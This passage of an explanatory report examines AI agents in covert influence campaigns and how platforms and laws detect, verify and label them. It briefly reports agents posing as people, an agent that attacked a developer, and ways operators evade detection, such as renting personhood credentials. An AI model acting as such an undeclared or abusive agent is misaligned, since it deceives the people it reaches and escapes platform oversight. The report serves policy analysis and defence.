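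AI should bring a bigger improvement in quality, because it can avoid the clumsy translations that made some of Doppelganger's ads look foreign. Schroeder and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by M. Wack and three other researchers as evidence that AI tools can increase propaganda output without making it less credible. But running a believable account for months is harder than producing a good paragraph, and Anews reports that the agent-run campaigns were relatively crude.

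There is no sign yet that agents help influence campaigns reach more people. The network that Meta traced to France and Spain built its large following with patriotic ads, which don't depend on AI. IntelEye tried commenting and replying, which suits agents better because they can do it all day, but its founder said this did not work very well.

The effects on opinion are unknown. Nobody has published a before-and-after survey of people exposed to one of the 2026 campaigns, like the one Eady and colleagues used to study the Internet Research Agency. DiResta accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

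### Evidence from the 2026 US midterms

Ynet reports that American officials feared agents would appear in large numbers before the congressional elections in November. In a different kind of case documented during that campaign, a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The video appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began in the state. It had links to Russia and was probably made with AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the video's false claims.

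Jessica Brandt, who wrote the analysis and used to direct the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, thinks a chatbot can give a false claim more credibility than any social media post could. This kind of campaign needs one story that AI tools will pick up and people who then ask about it, but hardly any accounts. Those people are already looking for an answer, so getting their attention is much easier than usual. The case doesn't show how many people asked or whether any of them changed their vote.

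Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University think Russian influence campaigns now mostly try to change what people talk about, so changing votes may not be the aim. They study Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spreads made-up stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. With their colleagues, they followed the stories through social media and into Google searches, according to Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. Searches are a useful measure because they show that someone was interested enough to look a story up, though some people may search because they doubt the story.

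Agents could be more useful for getting people to discuss a topic than for changing their beliefs, since many accounts raising the same subject might be enough to get it noticed. It will be hard to establish whether they did this in the midterms. Jackson says the US government may have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor influence operations, so a small number of reports would be weak evidence that there were few agent-run accounts.

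## What platforms and laws do about undeclared agents

Platforms look for undeclared agents, ask suspicious accounts to prove that a person is present, and require some AI accounts to carry a label. Legislators have mostly chosen to require labels. Researchers have tested these measures much less thoroughly than they have tested how well chatbots persuade people.

### Detection by behaviour

Meta looks for covert networks mainly by how accounts behave, such as which ones act together, and much less by what they post. In its August 2026 report, Meta concluded that this approach still works against influence operations that use AI. This makes sense because a language model improves an operator's text but doesn't hide the links between accounts. For example, most of the mass-produced accounts in Pakistan were dormant, so there was hardly any text to classify, but Meta still found them.

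However, this conclusion applies only to the networks that Meta found. If 100 careless networks and 50 careful ones are active, and behavioural signals expose 90% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones, the platform removes 95 networks. It can truthfully report that behavioural signals exposed all 95, but it has missed 55 others, including 45 of the 50 careful ones. Meta itself expects defenders' advantage to be temporary.

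A better test of detection needs someone outside the platform who knows how many accounts there were to find. IntelEye's experiment unintentionally provided such a test. Meta said its automated systems had removed most of the company's accounts, which supports Meta's claim, although some of the 10,000 may already have been unusable when IntelEye bought them. The University of Zurich's experiment suggests that detection is less reliable, since Reddit's moderators learned of it only from the researchers. Platforms could run such tests deliberately by letting independent researchers operate harmless accounts and publishing the share that the platforms' systems detect.

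Removing a network doesn't always keep its operators away. Doppelganger's daily activity on Meta's platforms stopped for more than a month in early 2026, then resumed with ads about Hungary's election. Meta says it caught these ads before the vote, but it also says enforcement displaces threats and rarely eliminates them.

### The No Kings suspension

On 17 October 2026, Meta's automated security system suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings Coalition, an anti-Trump group. The coalition was holding nearly 3,000 events that day, partly to encourage early voting in the midterm elections. The account was offline for about 90 minutes, and the organisers regained full access only later that afternoon, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension*.

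Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, first blamed unusually frequent posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said the problem was mainly reading. A tool based on Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate, in bursts that resembled bot traffic. An automated review identified the mistake about an hour after the suspension.

IBTimes UK's *Meta Blames Claude AI for No Kings Instagram Ban* points out that Meta didn't say which tool it was, who ran it or why the system connected it with the No Kings account. The organisers or someone else might have been using it. It is also unclear whether "normal" meant normal for that account or for an average user, which matters because a campaign's staff would probably read far more than usual on such a day.

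The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours, according to The New Republic's *Meta Defends Blocking No Kings’ Instagram in the Middle of Event*. This is a good answer to Meta's first explanation but doesn't address the second. Senator Chris Murphy called for an investigation and criticised Meta's closeness to President Trump. Nobody has shown that Meta targeted the group, but the suspicion is hard to dispel because Meta changed its explanation and left out the most important details.

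If Stone's second explanation is right, the system correctly detected software, and Meta's mistake was suspending the account, since a tool that reads public pages deceives nobody. Meta could have slowed the tool's requests or asked the account's owners about it, and kept suspension for accounts that mislead people. Because most accounts belong to people, even an accurate detector will wrongly flag many real users, so the penalty for a first flag should be easy to reverse. Ninety minutes offline would hardly matter to most users, but it mattered a lot to this protest group because it was the group's busiest day.

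### Asking accounts to prove that a person is there

X began a campaign against automated accounts in February 2026, shortly after OpenClaw became popular. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, warned that X would probably suspend an account and any associated accounts "if a human is not tapping on the screen", even if the owner was only experimenting. He advised people to wait before connecting their agents, or to use X's official interface for software, according to Mint's *Days after AI Spam warning, X rolls out automation detection measures*. Taken literally, the rule covers harmless agents, such as one that posts weather forecasts, as well as agents that pose as voters.

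Montti (2026), in *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*, reports that X spent 24 hours in July posting live updates on its campaign against chatbot spam. Such updates can show what the spam looks like, but judging the campaign's effect would require counting bots the same way before and after it.

X added a "liveness check" in October. When its systems flag an account for activity that looks automated, the user may have to submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X also plans to let people wave a hand in front of the camera. Hutchinson mentions reports that X's bot problem has, if anything, worsened since Elon Musk bought the company.

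The check shows only that a person was present when it was completed, so an agent could write the account's posts the next day. It should still be useful against large networks, because the work grows with the number of accounts. If each check takes a minute, someone running 1,000 accounts needs nearly 17 hours to complete them all, while the owner of one loosely instructed agent can pass honestly in a minute.

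Reddit announced similar measures in March 2026. Permitted automated accounts carry an "[App]" label, which developers can get by registering their software. If an account shows signs of automation, such as posting unusually fast, Reddit may ask for confirmation that a person is behind it and may restrict the account if it fails the check. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), Reddit wants outside services to run these checks so that neither Reddit nor the service learns both a user's identity and their Reddit username.

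To check that users are human, Reddit prefers to start with passkeys, which let people sign in with a device they own, but it admits that a passkey proves only that "a human probably did something". It considers government ID the least private and least secure option and uses it only where the law requires, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. Reddit has no plans to stop people from posting text that AI wrote for them.

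These measures might not have stopped the Zurich experiment, because the researchers could have passed the check for each account themselves. Repeating it for dozens of accounts would have been tedious but manageable for a research team.

Reddit also says it removes around 100,000 accounts a day. Like Meta's counts of networks, this figure doesn't show how many accounts Reddit misses, and it may include the same spammers returning under new names. Smaller platforms may not be able to keep up. The news site Digg shut down its app a few weeks before Reddit's announcement and said it couldn't control its bots, according to Jacobs in *Reddit cracks down on bots with new labels and human verification*.

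### Personhood credentials

A *personhood credential* would let someone prove to a website that they are a person without revealing which person. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) set two requirements in *Personhood credentials*. An issuer, such as a government, must give each eligible person at most one credential. The holder must also have a separate pseudonym on each site, which neither the sites nor the issuer can link to the holder's activity elsewhere, even if they share their records.

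A forum could use these credentials to allow one account per person. Anyone it banned couldn't return with the same credential, although the forum would never learn their name. Issuers would check people offline, for example by inspecting a document in person, because AI can't yet pass as a person offline. Adler and colleagues are less confident in selfie checks, which AI can help fake. This is a reason to doubt one of X's options.

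Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, describes how to build something close to this from the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer their residents:

1. The wallet shows the person's identity data to an issuer.
2. The issuer signs a limited number of anonymous tokens without seeing them, so it can't recognise them later.
3. The person's browser spends one token when a site asks for it.
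4. The site checks the signature, and learns only that a trusted issuer vouched for someone.

Porcelli's token system would make synthetic consensus harder to produce. Ten accounts that complain about a tram line would need ten people to vouch for them, or fewer if the system allowed each person several tokens per site. It would not stop a single undeclared agent, because the design deliberately lets people pass their tokens to software. It also would not check content, so a verified person could publish machine-written text.

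#### Privacy

The strongest privacy protections are still mostly theoretical. Porcelli acknowledges that an ideal version, with one pseudonym per person on each site and no issuer in the middle, isn't possible with today's wallets. The version that could run now hides people's names, but a site can still see their network address unless they use an anonymity service such as Tor. It also doesn't give sites a lasting pseudonym for each person, so they couldn't use it to recognise someone they had banned.

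Existing age checks show what can happen when convenience comes first. In US states that require such checks, one company serves over 60% of the sites that verify age, according to research that Porcelli cites. The company often asks for a face photo, an identity document and the name of the site the person wants to visit. People who fear their government or employer may reasonably avoid any site that asks for proof of personhood, even if the cryptography is sound, because they cannot check it themselves.

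#### Exclusion

Porcelli defines a "person" as someone who holds the required identity data, which leaves out anyone without a suitable wallet or device. This probably affects undocumented migrants and people without smartphones most. Adler and colleagues suggest having several issuers that accept different kinds of proof. That would exclude fewer people, but someone who qualified with three issuers could hold three credentials, so platforms would have to account for this when they set limits.

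Other systems verify people without government documents. World, a company that Sam Altman co-founded, scans irises and says it has verified about 18 million people. This is a small share of social media users, so a large platform that required World's verification now would lock out most of its users.

#### Renting

People can sell the use of their credentials. Porcelli reports that "puppeteers" rented people's keys on Idena, an online network that verified people by having them all take a test at the same time. Issuing one credential per person doesn't help much if a few operators can control many credentials.

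The effect on a campaign's budget depends on how much people charge to rent out their credentials. At an invented price of $5 a month each, 1,000 credentials would add $5,000 to the roughly $6,900 that 1,000 iLands agents would cost in computing. That would discourage a hobbyist but not a government. People would probably charge more if they risked losing something they value. For example, if a credential gave its holder a lasting pseudonym on each site, someone who rented theirs out could lose their own access when a site banned the agent.

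### Rules that require disclosure

At the end of August 2026, Instagram said it would limit how widely it recommends accounts that feature AI-generated people but don't use its "AI-generated profile" label. Users had told the company they were frustrated to learn that apparently real people were synthetic, according to *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (Clarke, 2026). As Clarke describes it, the rule is about the person shown on the profile, so it doesn't seem to cover an agent that writes every comment but has a landscape as its picture. The penalty also matters most to influencers who depend on recommendations, and much less to accounts that reply to people or send them messages.

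#### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act divides its duties between *providers*, who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service under their own name, and *deployers*, who use one. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. The duty for text doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

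These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments that entered into force in July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but changed little in Article 50. The main concession is that providers of generative systems already on the market before August have until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks.

If a woman in Lyon lets her OpenClaw agent chat in Facebook gardening groups, she probably doesn't have to tell anyone, because the EU AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties of deployers. The system's provider may have to build in a notice, but it isn't clear who the provider is. The company behind the model supplied a general-purpose component, and OpenClaw's developers released a tool with many uses besides talking to strangers. Open-source software isn't exempt from the transparency rules in Article 50.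 The woman might count as a provider herself, because putting a system into service includes doing so for one's own use. Regulators or courts will have to settle this, and in the meantime other group members may not know they are talking to software.

#### California's bot law

California's law, in force since July 2019, applies to anyone, including private individuals, who uses a bot to communicate online with a person in California. Users break the law only if they intend to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message. Their purpose must also be to encourage a commercial transaction or influence a vote. Users who clearly disclose the bot are not liable.

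The law therefore doesn't cover an undeclared agent that befriends lonely people without selling anything. It most likely doesn't cover an agent that starts arguing about an election by itself either, because its owner didn't intend to deceive anyone. The law also counts an account as a bot only if a person is responsible for practically none of its actions, which might exclude accounts like those in the Zurich experiment.

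| Rule | Whom it binds | Is a private person's agent covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram's profile label | Accounts that feature AI-generated people | Yes, if the profile features such a person |
| EU duty to inform people that they are dealing with AI | Providers | Through its provider, if there is one; the owner has no duty as a deployer |
| EU duty to mark AI-generated output | Providers of generative systems | Through the provider of the system that generates the output |
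| EU duty to disclose deepfakes and some public-interest text | Deployers | No, if the use is purely personal and non-professional |
| California's bot law | Anyone who uses a bot on people in California | Yes, but only if the owner intends to deceive people about a sale or a vote |

Covert operators already hide their identity and location, so a labelling requirement is unlikely to deter them, though it can give authorities grounds to fine a company that sells covert operations. For everyone else, the benefit of labels is uncertain. Disclosure didn't make Chen and colleagues' chatbot less persuasive or protect Thongbue Wongbandue, and it can make people less cooperative. The best argument for labels may be that people have a right to know whom they are talking to, whether or not labels change anyone's behaviour.

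### Duties on people who release agents

Most of these rules apply after an agent has an account. Operators could also be required to test and register an agent before it runs, and to limit its activity and stay reachable while it runs. There is little evidence that such duties reduce harm, but past cases suggest which problems each one could solve.

#### Identification and a reachable operator

After the OpenClaw agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, he had no way to contact its owner, who eventually wrote to him anonymously. A registry of agents could have let the code-hosting site reach that person within hours. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes one for agents that act through a new kind of legal entity. Banks and other parties could use it to check an agent's credentials and trace its owner, much as they can look up a company today. The paper acknowledges that this infrastructure doesn't exist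 yet.

Governments have only started to work on identifying AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds that no digital identity framework in force covers them. A draft law in Vietnam would link software to the identity of its owner or manager, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has begun work on identity for agents. Neither would let others check whether an agent is staying within the authority its owner gave it.

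Registering agents also doesn't show how many operators there are, since one operator can register a thousand. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) treats this as an unsolved problem, because copying an agent costs almost nothing and agents have no equivalent of a fingerprint. A registry would therefore need to count the people responsible for agents as well as the agents. It could release their names only when someone has a serious complaint, which would protect those with good reasons to stay anonymous.

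#### Limits on what an agent may do

*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes certifying agents that act through a user's account. A certified agent would do only what the user had authorised, respect limits on how often it sends requests, collect no more data than it needs and keep a record that others can review. Permission would cover one task at a time, so an agent allowed to compare products would need separate permission to pay for them. On a social platform, permission to read posts shouldn't include permission to message strangers. If the tool in the No Kings case had been registered as read-only, Meta could have slowed it down without acting against the account.

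Limiting how many messages each agent can send may not protect the people who receive them. If the iLands messages that Jeff Sebo received in one week each came from a different agent, a limit of one message per agent per week would not have stopped any of them. With 77,508 active agents, that limit would still allow 77,508 messages a week. Platforms therefore also need to limit how many agents can contact the same person.

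It is also safer to enforce limits in the platform's server software than to write them in an agent's instructions, because the server's limits don't depend on the agent following its instructions. Moltbook's agents responded to changes in their checklist, which is some of the best evidence that platforms can change agents' behaviour through written rules, but this evidence concerns upvoting rather than harm.

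#### Tests before access

A platform could require an operator to run an agent in a closed copy of the site before letting it contact people. The test might include a moderator who bans the agent, a user who asks whether it is human and a budget that is about to run out, since agents have behaved badly in similar situations. Small tests can easily miss rare victims, however. Suppose that an agent harms only the most vulnerable 2% of users, like one of the models that Williams and colleagues trained. If a test uses 50 randomly chosen users, the chance that it includes none of the vulnerable ones is

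0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%.

With 200 users, the chance falls to about 2%. The testers would also have to read the individual conversations, because an average over 200 users could still look fine.

Large companies can afford such tests more easily than hobbyists can. A platform could require only a short test for a labeled agent that posts in one forum, and a much longer one for an agent that sends private messages to strangers.
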